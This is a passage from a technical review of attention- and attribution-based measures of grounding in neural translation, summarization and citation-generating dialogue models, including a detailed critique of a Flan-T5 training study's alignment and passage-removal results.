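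Source contributions detect fully detached translations better than attention does, but they are worse at detecting other hallucinations. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022), which introduced this use of ALTI+, also reports a more demanding measure. When the ALTI+ detector had to find 90% of the fully detached translations, 67.4% of those it flagged were genuine, compared with 31.0% for a detector using the model's probability. For all hallucinations together, the figures were 12.5% and 13.9%. Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging the source's contribution over the whole translation hides a few invented words among many sound ones. Another contribution-based detector, from *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023), beat strong quality-estimation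 classifiers on English–Chinese and German–English.

The attention detectors also miss translations that simply copy the German sentence, because the weights still move through the source as they should. A copy depends on the source and has the same meaning, so it meets both conditions of grounding even though it fails as a translation.

These results may not carry over well to other models. In NLLB-200, the end-of-sentence token is a dominant attention sink, so a large distance from equal shares would mean little. Guerreiro and colleagues saw similar trends for Romanian and Nepali, using labels derived from quality ratings. But Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) had people annotate 18 translation directions for *HalOmi* and found that conclusions from a single language pair largely did not hold.

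### Which layers show detachment, and what summaries add

In *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026) repeated the German–English test for each decoder layer. Averaged over layers, distance from equal attention scored 93.7 for fully detached translations, 62.9 for strongly detached ones and 56.8 for repetitive ones. A new measure, which checks whether the largest weight stays on the same source token from step to step, scored 95.7 for fully detached translations. In these translations, one source token had the largest weight at almost every step, whatever the decoder was writing.

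In the last layer, distance from equal attention scored only 75.0 for fully detached translations and fell below chance for the other two types (46.1 and 37.4). Guerreiro and colleagues reported 96.4 for fully detached translations from that same layer. The order of averaging probably explains much of the gap. Suppose a decoder attends to each of four source words in turn. Its average weights are equal, so their distance $W$ is 0, but the distance at each single step is 0.75. A decoder stuck on one word gets 0.75 either way. Guerreiro and colleagues averaged the weights before measuring the distance, which separates the two decoders. Onyshchuk and colleagues measured the distance at each step and then averaged, which gives both decoders 0.75.

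Onyshchuk and colleagues also tested the method on news summaries, using T5's attention weights. It distinguished faithful from unfaithful summaries with a balanced accuracy of 57.2% on one dataset and 57.6% on another, where guessing gives 50%. MiniCheck, a model trained to compare a claim with a text, scored 69.9% and 74.3%. Even the attention method's low scores are optimistic, because Onyshchuk and colleagues chose the cut-off on the test data. The benchmark collects summaries from many systems, so T5's weights probably describe how T5 processes a finished summary, not how the original system generated it.

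Their explanation is that a decoder can attend to the right words and still misstate what they say, producing an unfaithful summary. Measuring how concentrated the attention weights are cannot detect this error. Attention can show that a decoder did not use its source, but checking whether the source supports the output requires comparing the two texts.

### The words people use to choose a pronoun

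Translating "it" into French means choosing between "il" and "elle", and the choice depends on a noun that may be several sentences back. In *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?*, Yin, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) asked 20 professional translators to choose the right pronoun and highlight the words that helped them. The translators were right 78.4% of the time without context and 95.9% of the time with the five previous sentences in both languages. The resulting dataset, SCAT, has about 14,000 examples.

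When a Transformer that received the same five sentences translated the pronoun, it gave the highlighted words 0.13 of its cross-attention weight, compared with 0.04 under equal weights. The difference was small by another measure. Someone going through the tokens in order of cross-attention would have to check 11.3 on average to reach a highlighted word, compared with 12.6 under equal weights. The encoder's self-attention put 0.61 on the highlighted words, so the encoder may have added information about the noun to the vector for "it", where the decoder could use that information without attending to the noun.

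Yin and colleagues then trained the model to attend to the words that people had highlighted. The share of cross-attention on those words rose to as much as 0.63, and models trained this way chose the right pronoun 14.7% more often, in relative terms. In one example, the ordinary model refers to a report ("rapport", masculine) as "elle", and the retrained one correctly writes "il". This is some evidence that the attention weights matter, but the training also taught the model which noun a pronoun refers to, and that knowledge could have improved its pronoun choices without acting through the attention weights.

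The highlights are an imperfect standard too. Two translators' selections agreed only moderately (average F1 of 0.52). A text also often mentions the noun more than once, and *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (2024) points out that such a test may penalise a model for using a mention that wasn't highlighted. It also found that a sentence-level model attributed about as much to the highlighted words as a model that receives the context joined to the sentence, so a high share of attribution to those words is weak evidence that a model has learned to use context.

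### Comparing outputs with and without context

In *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) present a two-step method, PECoRe, that first tests whether a translation depends on context and then looks for the words responsible. In their example, "Are they at the hotel?" follows a sentence about women, and the model translates it as "Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?".

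PECoRe first feeds the same translation to the model without the context and compares the probability of each token:

$$P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}, C) - P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $C$ is the context, $x$ the current sentence and $y_{<i}$ the translation so far. "Elles" becomes much less likely, while "hôtel" hardly changes, so only "elles" counts as sensitive to context. In the second step, PECoRe finds what the model would have written after "Sont-" without context, which is "ils". It then uses an attribution method, such as one based on gradients, to find the context words that favoured "elles" over "ils". The result is a list of pairs, each linking an output word to a cue.

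The first step matters because many correct words need no context. After training with context, the smallest model that Sarti and colleagues tested got 81% of the pronouns right in a cleaned subset of SCAT. It needed the context for 59% of the pronouns and would have chosen the same pronoun without it for the remaining 22%. On a set of handcrafted pronoun examples, it got 60% right, but only 24% because of the context. When the model would have chosen the right pronoun anyway, the context supports the pronoun, but the choice does not depend on it. A heatmap that highlighted the right noun in such a case would look convincing but would not explain why the model chose the pronoun.

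Tests that remove text can also mislead. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine tests that keep each input word with a probability equal to its importance score. An explanation with an average score of 0.6 keeps twice as many words as one with an average of 0.3, so it may look better at preserving the output merely because it keeps more text. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same share of words. Similarly, deleting a 200-token passage will often change an answer more than deleting a 20-token one, so a fair test compares each deletion with the removal of equally long text from elsewhere.

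Huang and Chan also run each test twice, once letting the model recompute its attention after the change and once holding the original weights fixed. With fixed weights, a change in the output comes mainly from the removed content, but a model that recomputes its weights can attend to other words instead, such as a second passage with the same date. If an answer changes only with fixed weights, the model was using the removed passage but could have given the same answer without it.

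## How attention patterns change with training, model size and input length

Alignment scores are easy to track during training or compare between models of different sizes. Each score describes one checkpoint, the state of a model saved at one point in training. Two checkpoints may differ in training data, number of heads or input length, and any of these differences can change the score even if both checkpoints use the cited passage to the same extent.

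### How aligned attention forms

An untrained attention head has random query and key matrices, so its attention weights are close to uniform. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, argue that a model first learns which words translate which, while these weights are still nearly uniform, and that this knowledge then leads it to attend to the right words.

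The first step works because words occur in the same sentence pairs as their translations. IBM Model 1, a statistical aligner from 1993, also uses this co-occurrence. For every sentence pair, it adds $1/L$ to the count of each combination of a source word and a target word, where $L$ is the number of source words. With the pairs "das Haus"–"the house" and "das Buch"–"the book", "Haus" gets 0.5 for "the" and 0.5 for "house", while "das" gets 1 for "the", 0.5 for "house" and 0.5 for "book". Dividing each count by the source word's total gives a probability of 0.5 that "Haus" translates as "house" and 0.25 that "das" does. When the aligner then splits "house" between the two source words in proportion to these probabilities, "Haus" gets two thirds.

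Snell and colleagues prove that a simplified network with uniform attention starts out the same way. At first, the probability of translating one word as another rises fastest for the word pairs with the highest counts.

The second step is easiest to see in a classifier with one attention layer. Let $\gamma_l$ be the log-odds of the correct label if the model attended only to position $l$. The model's actual log-odds are the weighted average $\bar\gamma = \sum_l \alpha_l \gamma_l$, and a small increase in the comparison score $a_l$ changes them by

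$$\frac{\partial \bar\gamma}{\partial a_l} = \alpha_l\,(\gamma_l - \bar\gamma) .$$

Training therefore raises the score of a position whose own evidence is better than average. In a four-word review with uniform weights, where "awful" has log-odds of 2 and the other words 0, the average is 0.5. The derivative is 0.375 for "awful" and −0.125 for each other word. If the model has not yet learned what any word indicates, all the log-odds are equal, so the derivative is zero everywhere and training does not change the weights.

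Snell and colleagues trained recurrent translation models with the attention weights frozen at uniform values. They then ranked input positions by how probable the correct word would be if the decoder received only that position's vector. For 36% of German–English output words, the position with the most attention in an ordinary model ranked in the top 5%, compared with 7% by chance. When the ranking came from the ordinary model itself, the figure was 55%. So a model can learn much, though not all, of what later guides attention before it has any alignment.

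They also built a task in which the first step should fail. The model has to copy its input, and every input contains the same 40 symbols in a different order. Each input symbol therefore occurs equally often with each output symbol, so the counts contain no information. Over 20 random starting points, the model sometimes never learned to copy. It learned the same task every time when the 40 symbols came from a larger set of 60, which made the counts informative.

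The model sometimes learned the harder version, so co-occurrence isn't necessary. Its success depended on the attention head's random starting values. An eight-head model was likely to fail if all eight heads had starting values that failed when tested alone, but one head with starting values that worked was enough for it to succeed. This suggests that chance helps determine which heads align, and that alignment may appear in different heads when a model is trained twice on the same data.

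Knowing the words isn't always enough either. The model always failed when it had to rearrange the symbols in a fixed scrambled order, even though the co-occurrence counts were as informative as in the easier copying task. Snell and colleagues attribute this to recurrent networks' tendency to move through the input in order. They did not test Transformers.

### Source and prefix over the course of training

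Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, followed a Transformer through training with a different measure, called layerwise relevance propagation. It starts from the score of the model's top-ranked next token and passes this score back through the network until it reaches the source and prefix tokens. If $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ adds to unit $j$ in the next layer, then $i$ receives the following part of $j$'s relevance $R_j$ (leaving out constants):

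$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j\, \frac{\max(0, z_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0, z_{kj})} .$$

A unit with relevance 0.6 and inputs of 2, 1 and −1 passes back 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The total relevance stays the same at each step, so the shares of all source and prefix tokens add up to 1. Unlike ALTI+, the method includes the feed-forward networks and explains a particular predicted token. However, its results depend on the rule, and a version that also counted negative inputs gave patterns that Voita and colleagues considered unreasonable.

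The model learned from one million English–French sentence pairs, and its training had three stages:

1. The source's share falls, and the contributions of both source and prefix tokens become more concentrated. Most of the change happens here.
2. The source's share rises again, and the model draws on more tokens.
3. The source's share reverses direction once more, but changes are small and the model slowly converges.

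After about 20,000 training batches, the contributions were close to their final values. With 20 million sentence pairs, the contributions then slowly became more concentrated again in a fourth stage.

Since the source's share falls and then rises, an early checkpoint can have the same share as a later one but translate much worse. Cross-attention weights cannot show these changes because they sum to one at every checkpoint. For example, a passage's alignment score could stay at 0.4 while the source's share fell from 0.7 to 0.5.

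*Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2021), a companion study, may explain the early fall. The study found that translation models first learn what text in the target language looks like, which they can do largely from the prefix. They then approach word-by-word translation, and finally learn more complicated changes of word order. According to *NMT Training through the Lens of SMT*, a short summary of the study, BLEU changes little during the last stage. Two checkpoints with equal BLEU scores can therefore differ in how they order words, and probably also in their attention patterns.

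In the 2020 study, which used up to 30 million sentence pairs, models trained on more data generally relied more on the source, and their source contributions were more concentrated. Two changes to the training objective also increased the source's share: replacing 10% of the target words with random ones, and training the model on its own translations.

The source's contribution also depended on the text the model was continuing. It was larger when the model continued its own translation than when it continued a human one, and it dropped sharply after a random, unrelated prefix, even one of a single token. It also fell as the translation got longer, so each test set in the study contained only sentences of one length. These effects make it hard to compare checkpoints. If each checkpoint generates its own translation, the scores describe different texts, but a shared translation may be closer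 to what one of the checkpoints would have generated.

### The passages a model trained on

In *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*, Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024) trained Fusion-in-Decoder models from the same version of T5, varying only the training passages. These models encode each passage separately. Each training question came with ten passages, of which one, two or three were relevant. A passage counted as relevant if it contained the answer and another model could extract the answer from it.

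All the models then received the same test questions, each with either 10 or 60 passages, three of them relevant. The table shows how much of the ninth decoder layer's attention went to the relevant passages at the first output token. The last two columns, calculated from these figures, show the average weight of a relevant passage divided by that of an irrelevant one.

| Relevant passages in training | Weight on relevant passages, 10 in total | Weight on relevant passages, 60 in total | Relevant against irrelevant, 10 in total | Relevant against irrelevant, 60 in total |
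|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 47.4% | 11.3% | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 of 10 | 51.9% | 15.1% | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 1 of 10 | 56.3% | 21.8% | 3.0 | 5.3 |

Models trained to find one useful passage among ten concentrated their attention more than models trained with three useful passages. The difference appears mainly in the upper layers. In the first layer, all three models gave the relevant passages 31% to 32% of the weight, barely more than the 30% expected from uniform attention. Averaging over all twelve layers reduces the gap between the first and last models from 8.9 to 3.5 percentage points.

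A higher score did not always go with better answers. When three of the ten passages were relevant, the model with the most attention on them answered 88.6% of questions correctly, and the model with the least answered 93.0%. Akimoto and colleagues suggest that a very selective model overlooks information in some of the relevant passages. When only one of the ten was relevant, the more selective model did better, answering 69.8% correctly against 53.9% for the other.

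Akimoto and colleagues also forced the models to divide their attention between relevant and irrelevant passages in a fixed ratio. This brought the models' accuracies closer together, so the differences in attention account for part of the differences in performance. But they tested only one size of T5, on questions with short answers, and a program labelled the relevant passages. If other tasks behave similarly, the alignment score of a model trained in stages on different data, such as Pandya's Flan-T5, could change only because the share of useful passages changed.

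### Longer inputs and flatter weights

The table also shows a strong effect of input length. Adding 50 irrelevant passages cut the first model's weight on the relevant ones from 47.4% to 11.3%, although the weight on a relevant passage relative to an irrelevant one rose slightly. Softmax divides a fixed total among all the tokens, so every added token takes some weight from the others.

*Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation* (Chi, Fan and Rudnicky, 2023) reports this flattening in the encoder self-attention of Flan-T5-XL. When the input grew from 512 to about 15,000 tokens in a task about finding the first topic of a conversation, the average highest weight fell from 0.28 to 0.12, and entropy, which measures spread, rose from 3.47 to 6.63. Cross-attention also uses softmax, so it should flatten for the same reason, but the size of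 the effect may differ.

A calculation shows what this does to an alignment score. Assume that each of the 20 tokens in a cited passage has a comparison score of 2, and every other token has 0. Before softmax divides by the total, a passage token counts $e^2 = 7.39$ and any other token counts 1, so the passage receives

$$M = \frac{20 \times 7.39}{20 \times 7.39 + (n - 20)} .$$

| Input length $n$ | Total weight on the passage | Per-token score | Per-token score divided by $1/n$ |
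|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.032 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 0.28 | 0.014 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.0066 | 6.6 |

The query matches the passage equally well in every row, yet the per-token score falls to a fifth of its first value. Dividing by the uniform baseline overcorrects, and the score doubles instead. The baseline is still useful for comparing passages within one input, but not across inputs of different lengths. In this example, the ratio of the average weight inside the passage to the average weight outside it can be compared across lengths, because it is always 7.39.

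That ratio is not a general solution, because it rose from 3.0 to 5.3 in the most selective of Akimoto and colleagues' models. Averaging over heads can cause such a rise. If one head gives each relevant passage 100 times the weight of an irrelevant one and another weights all passages equally, their averaged weights give a ratio of about 4 with 10 passages and 15 with 60. Comparing checkpoints on the same inputs, as Akimoto and colleagues did, is safer.

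Flattening can also affect what the model writes. Chi and colleagues sharpened the encoder's attention by dividing the comparison scores by a number below 1, called a temperature, chosen so that the highest weights returned to their usual size. This raised Flan-T5-XL's accuracy at finding one line among 680 from 26% to 62%. A lower alignment score on a long input can therefore reflect both the arithmetic of softmax and a real loss of information, and the score alone does not separate them.

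### More heads and layers in the average

Larger models usually have more layers and more heads per layer. If the number of heads that align does not grow in proportion, the average alignment across all heads falls even when the best heads align equally well. For each version of Whisper, OpenAI lists the cross-attention heads that follow word timing. The table compares the number of listed heads with the total, using the layer and head counts in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper.

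The values in the last column are calculated, not measured. Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments with one encoder vector per 20 milliseconds, which gives 1,500 positions. The calculation assumes that each listed head puts 0.9 of its weight on the correct position and that all other heads spread their weight evenly across positions.

| Whisper version | Cross-attention heads | Listed heads | Listed heads in the last layer | Average weight on the right position |
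|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 24 | 6 | 5 of 6 | 0.23 |
| Base | 48 | 8 | 4 of 8 | 0.15 |
| Small | 144 | 10 | 0 of 12 | 0.063 |
| Medium | 384 | 6 | 1 of 16 | 0.015 |
| Large, first version | 640 | 9 | 0 of 20 | 0.013 |
| Large, second version | 640 | 23 | 0 of 20 | 0.033 |

The average falls by a factor of 17 from the tiny model to the first large one, even though the listed heads are assumed to be equally good. Using only the last layer makes the comparison worse, because all the listed heads in the large models are in earlier layers. The last-layer average would be 0.75 in the tiny model and 0.0007 in either large one.

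The two large versions have the same architecture, but OpenAI trained the second for 2.5 times as many passes over the data and added methods to prevent overfitting. Their lists of aligning heads have no heads in common, so a researcher who reused the first version's head positions in the second would average none of the heads listed for it. Training data also makes a difference. The list for the English-only medium model has 18 heads, while the list for the multilingual medium model has six.

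These lists are only a rough guide to how many heads align, because the best heads vary between recordings. Yeh and colleagues' results for two sizes of Whisper show how much the choice of heads matters. When they averaged the upper half of the layers and used Whisper's usual tokens, the medium model scored 64.0 for word timing and the second version of the large model scored 58.4. When they filtered heads for each recording and used characters as tokens, the scores were 80.7 and 78.9. Most of the larger model's apparent disadvantage disappeared, though the change of tokens may have contributed. The comparison does not isolate size, because the large model was also trained for longer.

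The two larger speech models of Papi and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison, and size hardly mattered between them. But random starting values can affect which heads align, so a difference between two sizes means little unless it is larger than the difference between two training runs of the same size. Neither study measured how much runs of the same size differ.

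## Alignment scores for Flan-T5 over four training stages

Pandya's dialogue study, XKD-Dial, measured attention to cited passages in three sizes of Flan-T5 over four stages of training. It also removed the passages and counted the citations that disappeared. Both results are available for most checkpoints, so readers can check whether a higher alignment score goes with greater dependence on the passage. In two of the three models, the two measures moved in opposite directions between the start of training and stage 3.

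### The task and the stages

Each prompt contains a user's question, a numbered list of passages and an instruction to respond with citations such as [1] and [2]. The expected answers usually begin with the citation, for instance "As noted in [1], No, outside beverages are not allowed." Pandya combined three English dialogue collections and used a translation model to produce Hindi versions. This gave 135,000 training examples and 7,500 test examples, a little over half of them in English.

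The three Flan-T5 models are Base (250 million parameters), Large (780 million) and XL (3 billion). Three decoder-only models, LLaMA-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, went through the same stages:

1. Translation between English and Hindi, in a single pass through the data.
2. English dialogue with citations.
3. Dialogue with citations in both languages, with Hindi weighted at 60%.
4. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes four answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average.

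In stage 4, a correct citation adds 5 to the reward, a wrong one subtracts 5, and a citation number that matches no passage subtracts 10. The reward also includes a check on whether the passages support the answer, but not on whether the answer depends on them. This stage left the alignment scores and removal results of all three Flan-T5 models unchanged to three decimals.

### Three measures

The first measure is the alignment score for the cited passage, averaged over layers and heads that Pandya does not specify. The removal test, which Pandya calls causal grounding, measures the share of citation markers that disappear when a cited passage is removed. "As released" in the table means Flan-T5 before any of the four stages.

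| Model | Measure | As released | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Alignment score | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.035 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Base | Markers lost | 0.647 | 0.691 | not reported | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Large | Alignment score | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Large | Markers lost | 0.656 | 0.630 | not reported | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| XL | Alignment score | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
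| XL | Markers lost | 0.960 | 0.964 | not reported | 0.808 | 0.808 |

According to a footnote, the test set has 100 examples. The stage 3 shares match 88, 90 and 80 lost markers out of 99, which suggests about one marker per answer. With 99 markers, each share has a margin of error of six to eight percentage points. The rises of 24 and 25 points in Base and Large and the fall of 15 points in XL are therefore too large to be sampling noise, but the small changes between the released models and stage 1 could be.

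The third measure, gradient saliency, scores each input token by how strongly it affects the output. The scores became more spread out during training. In Base, their entropy rose from 4.36 to 4.50 and the top five tokens' share fell from 0.378 to 0.326. The other two models changed in the same direction. Pandya infers that trained models use more of the context. This may be true, but the measure doesn't separate the cited passage from the rest of the prompt, so it cannot show whether the passage became more important.

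### The case that stage 2 redirects attention

Pandya concludes that stage 2 teaches the decoder to attend to the cited passage when it writes the citation marker. There is a good case for part of this conclusion. In Flan-T5, the passages can reach the decoder only through cross-attention, so a model that learns to use them has to learn to do so through cross-attention. The Base model's score rose slightly during translation training and then by more than half in the first stage with cited dialogue. The Large model's score also rose, from 0.032 to 0.037.

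XL produced only empty answers after stage 2. After stage 3, it could write full cited answers, and its score had risen from 0.004 to 0.026. So each model's score rose when it learned to answer from passages. Izacard and Grave trained a retriever for question answering on cross-attention scores, so attention to a passage can carry information about how useful the passage is. The fall in stage 3 doesn't necessarily count against this reading, because a passage can contribute as much as before with less weight if its value vectors get longer.

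The part about the citation marker has much less support, because the score averages over every output token. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, three of which form the marker, and the cited passage also has 20 tokens. The passage's tokens can receive at most 0.05 each on average at any step. If only the three marker steps changed, from 0.022 to this maximum, the score would rise by 0.004. Base's score rose by 0.013, so with answers and passages of this length, most of the increase would have to come from the other tokens.

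Base's citations hardly changed. Its English Citation-F1, which measures whether the answer cites the right passage numbers, was 0.960 as released, 0.956 after stage 1 and 0.980 after stage 2. The wording changed far more, with English BLEU rising from 0.007 to 0.172. The higher alignment score may therefore reflect attention to the passage while the decoder writes the content of the answer. That would be encouraging for grounding, but the study doesn't claim it, and checking it would require scoring citation markers and content words separately.

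### Attention and removal results diverge

Between the start and end of training, Large's alignment score fell from 0.030 to 0.022, while the share of markers lost rose from 65.6% to 90.9%. XL as released had an alignment score of only 0.003, yet 96% of its markers disappeared with their passages. Training multiplied its alignment score by almost nine and reduced the share of markers lost to 81%. In Base, the alignment score rose by 0.002 and the share of markers lost rose by 24 percentage points.

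Pandya does not report the correlation between the two measures. The values in the table give −0.73 over the nine points for the released models, stage 1 and stage 3. This excludes stage 4, which would only count stage 3 twice. On this evidence, models with higher alignment scores tended to depend less on their passages.

A standard significance test gives this correlation a p-value of about 0.02, but the test assumes nine independent observations. The nine checkpoints come from three models, and each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before. The correlation also depends heavily on two nearly identical XL checkpoints, the released model and stage 1. Without them it is −0.40 over seven points, which could easily be chance.

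The missing stage 2 results matter even more, because the scores of Base and Large peak there. If both models had lost 90% of their markers at stage 2, the correlation over eleven points would weaken to −0.37. There are therefore too few data points to establish a negative relationship, but they do show that the alignment score cannot replace the removal test across these checkpoints.

According to the study's text, all three sizes peak at stage 2, but XL's score there is 0.000. XL generates no output at that stage, so there are no tokens to average over and the zero doesn't indicate low attention. The score should be missing, as it is for the same checkpoint under gradient saliency.

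### What the released models probably wrote

XL's answers may have been little more than "[1]", which would help explain its combination of almost no attention and almost complete dependence. As released, it scored 0.955 on English Citation-F1 but only 0.002 on BLEU, and Pandya describes it at this stage as producing the form of a citation but not the substance. It scored 0.097 on both ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest shared sequence. A bare "[1]" shares one word with the expected answer, so it would score about 0.095 on both if the expected answer had 20 words. Base and Large had similar English ROUGE scores before training.

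If this is right, the highest grounding scores in the study belong to answers that contain no statement. The alignment scores before and after stage 2 would also average over different things, since a bare marker takes only a few steps in which the model picks a number, while a full answer is mostly ordinary words. The score could therefore rise from one checkpoint to the next even if attention at the marker stayed the same.

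The citation markers may have been easy to guess. After stage 3, all three Flan-T5 models, Gemma and Mistral had an English Citation-F1 of 0.980, although they range from 250 million to 7 billion parameters and their answers differ widely in quality. The simplest explanation is that nearly all the expected English answers cite [1], so a model can reach 0.980 by always writing [1]. The three expected English answers that the study prints from its test examples all cite [1].

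### Missing comparisons

Pandya says the cited tokens receive disproportionate attention but gives no uniform baseline or prompt lengths. A score of 0.019 is about what each token would receive under uniform attention in a 53-token prompt.

Entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of tokens, so if the study used natural logarithms, XL's entropy of 4.53 in the saliency results requires prompts of at least about 93 tokens. Uniform attention would then give each token at most about 0.011. The trained models' scores are probably higher, which supports the claim. Unless the prompts exceed 333 tokens, XL's score of 0.003 is below the uniform level, perhaps because an attention sink took much of the weight.

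Even a score well above uniform attention would not show that the decoder attends more to the cited passage than to the other passages. The average over prompt tokens includes the instruction and punctuation, which a decoder may not need to attend to much. The study doesn't compare the cited passage with uncited passages in the same prompt, which would be the useful comparison.

Differences between the models and stages add to the uncertainty. Base has 12 decoder layers and the other two have 24, so an average over all layers covers fewer heads in Base. Akimoto and colleagues found that the mix of useful and useless training passages can also change how selective attention becomes. Pandya does not report this mix for stages 2 and 3, and stage 1 had no passages to choose from.

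### Hindi in a vocabulary built without it

Stage 3 introduces Hindi dialogue, but Flan-T5 can hardly read or write Hindi. It uses the original T5 vocabulary, described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). The 32,000 entries come from English text with smaller amounts of German, French and Romanian, and according to the paper, the model can process only a fixed set of languages. Characters missing from the vocabulary become a single "unknown" token.

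*Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (2022) found that in Wikipedia text, T5's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, turned 42.82% of Hindi tokens into "unknown", compared with 0.15% for English. It produced 1.64 tokens per Hindi word, so about 0.7 of them were unknown. Most of the others are probably word-boundary marks, digits and punctuation, so the model can't tell most Hindi words apart.

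Users of Flan-T5 have reported this problem on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In *Non-English languages not working*, diwank posted a Hindi prompt that failed, and a reply confirmed that the tokenizer is for English only, although the model's description lists Hindi. In *Flan-T5 tokenizer supports neither Chinese nor many code-related tokens*, a reply to michaelroyzen recommended a different model and tokenizer for multilingual work. Pandya describes no change to the vocabulary.

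The Hindi results fit this explanation. After stage 3, the three Flan-T5 models had a Hindi BLEU of 0.001, which Pandya attributes to BLEU's poor handling of Hindi word forms and word order. But Gemma scored 0.153 on the same test with the same metric. Base's Hindi ROUGE-1 is much higher, at 0.691, but it may measure little besides citation numbers. As a forum thread titled *ROUGE score problem* explains, the usual ROUGE software deletes every character except English letters and digits. A Hindi answer with one citation then becomes a single number, which would explain why Base's ROUGE-L is also 0.691.

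Pandya also attributes Large's better Hindi scores before training to more Hindi in its pretraining data. Flan-T5 is based on T5 1.1, which was pretrained only on English web text according to *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts* (2022). That text does contain some Hindi, but *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* estimates only 328,000 Hindi tokens in a sample with 17.8 billion English tokens.

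The alignment scores probably include Hindi answers. LLaMA wrote no citations in English from stage 2 onward but still has a removal score at stage 3, so at least some of its test examples must have been in Hindi. If Flan-T5 had the same examples, its score averages over English passages and Hindi passages that were mostly unknown tokens. On English, Base and Large each had the same Citation-F1 and nearly the same BLEU after stage 3 as after stage 2, but their alignment scores fell by 46% and 41%. A change in how the models handled Hindi could have caused this drop without any change in English. Separate scores for the two languages would show whether it did.

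### What a vanishing marker shows

Removing a passage is a stronger test than reading attention weights, but Pandya does not say whether the test removes the passage's number along with its text. A model could always copy the first number in the list without reading any passage. If the whole entry for passage [1] were removed, this model would write "[2]" instead, and the test would count the original "[1]" as grounded. If only the text were removed, the model would still write "[1]" and score zero.

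A citation marker can also depend on a passage's text while the answer comes from memory. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with prompts that contained one numbered document. The document either answered the question or was an irrelevant sentence of similar structure, and its number was available in both cases. They then copied internal vectors from one run into the other and measured whether the model was more likely to open a citation or end the sentence.

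For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", one important vector was at "Uganda" in the question. Swapping this vector between two runs with the same question was enough to restore or break the citation. The vector seems to encode that the document mentions the same name. The vector at the answer word was not among the most decisive. When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the components that promote citing by 20%, more than 90% of missing citations appeared, with hardly any effect on the correctness of the answers. They conclude that the decision to cite can run in parallel with answering. In such a model, removing the document would remove the citation even if the model could answer "Kampala" without it.

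A few shared words can have a similar effect. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) reports that when four words from a claim were planted in an otherwise unrelated passage, an instruction-tuned model cited that passage in 10.7% of cases across four datasets, ranging from 2.9% to 14.8%. These citations depended on the planted words in the passage, but the passage did not supply the claim.

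The opposite error is also possible. In one *ProvenAI* (2026) example, a model correctly answered that two film-makers had the same nationality and cited the right documents. Ten documents were then removed one at a time. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or the set of citations. This is a single case, but it shows why a removal test needs a control that removes uncited passages. Without one, we can't tell whether a marker vanished because its passage was removed or because any change to the prompt alters the answer.

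In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, usually a date, everywhere in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that reports the new value is using the passages, and one that repeats the old value is relying on memory. They then checked how well the effect of removing single passages distinguishes the two cases. This measure scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

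Abbas and colleagues say the result is weak because removal takes support away from all possible answers at once, without forcing the model to choose between what it remembers and what the passage says. Citation markers didn't help distinguish claims answered from memory from those taken from the passages. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages.

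The rise in Base and Large from about 65% to 90% is therefore good evidence that their citation markers came to depend more on something in the removed entries. That could be the facts, a matching name or the number itself, and the content of the answer would be grounded only if it were the facts.

### Zeros for decoder-only models

Pandya gives Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral an alignment score of 0.000 "by construction" and acknowledges that this is a constraint of the measurement. The score is undefined for these models, although they attend to the passages through self-attention.

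*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) averages the attention from a span of output to a region of an image. The alignment score does much the same for a passage, but the paper's method keeps each layer and head separate. The same calculation would work for a cited passage in a decoder-only model, though it would need a different uniform baseline from Flan-T5's because self-attention also covers the answer generated so far.

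The removal results do allow a comparison between architectures. After stage 3, Gemma and Mistral kept all their citation markers when the cited passages were removed. Pandya concludes that decoder-only models learn the format of citations without grounding, and that cross-attention prevents this in encoder-decoder models.

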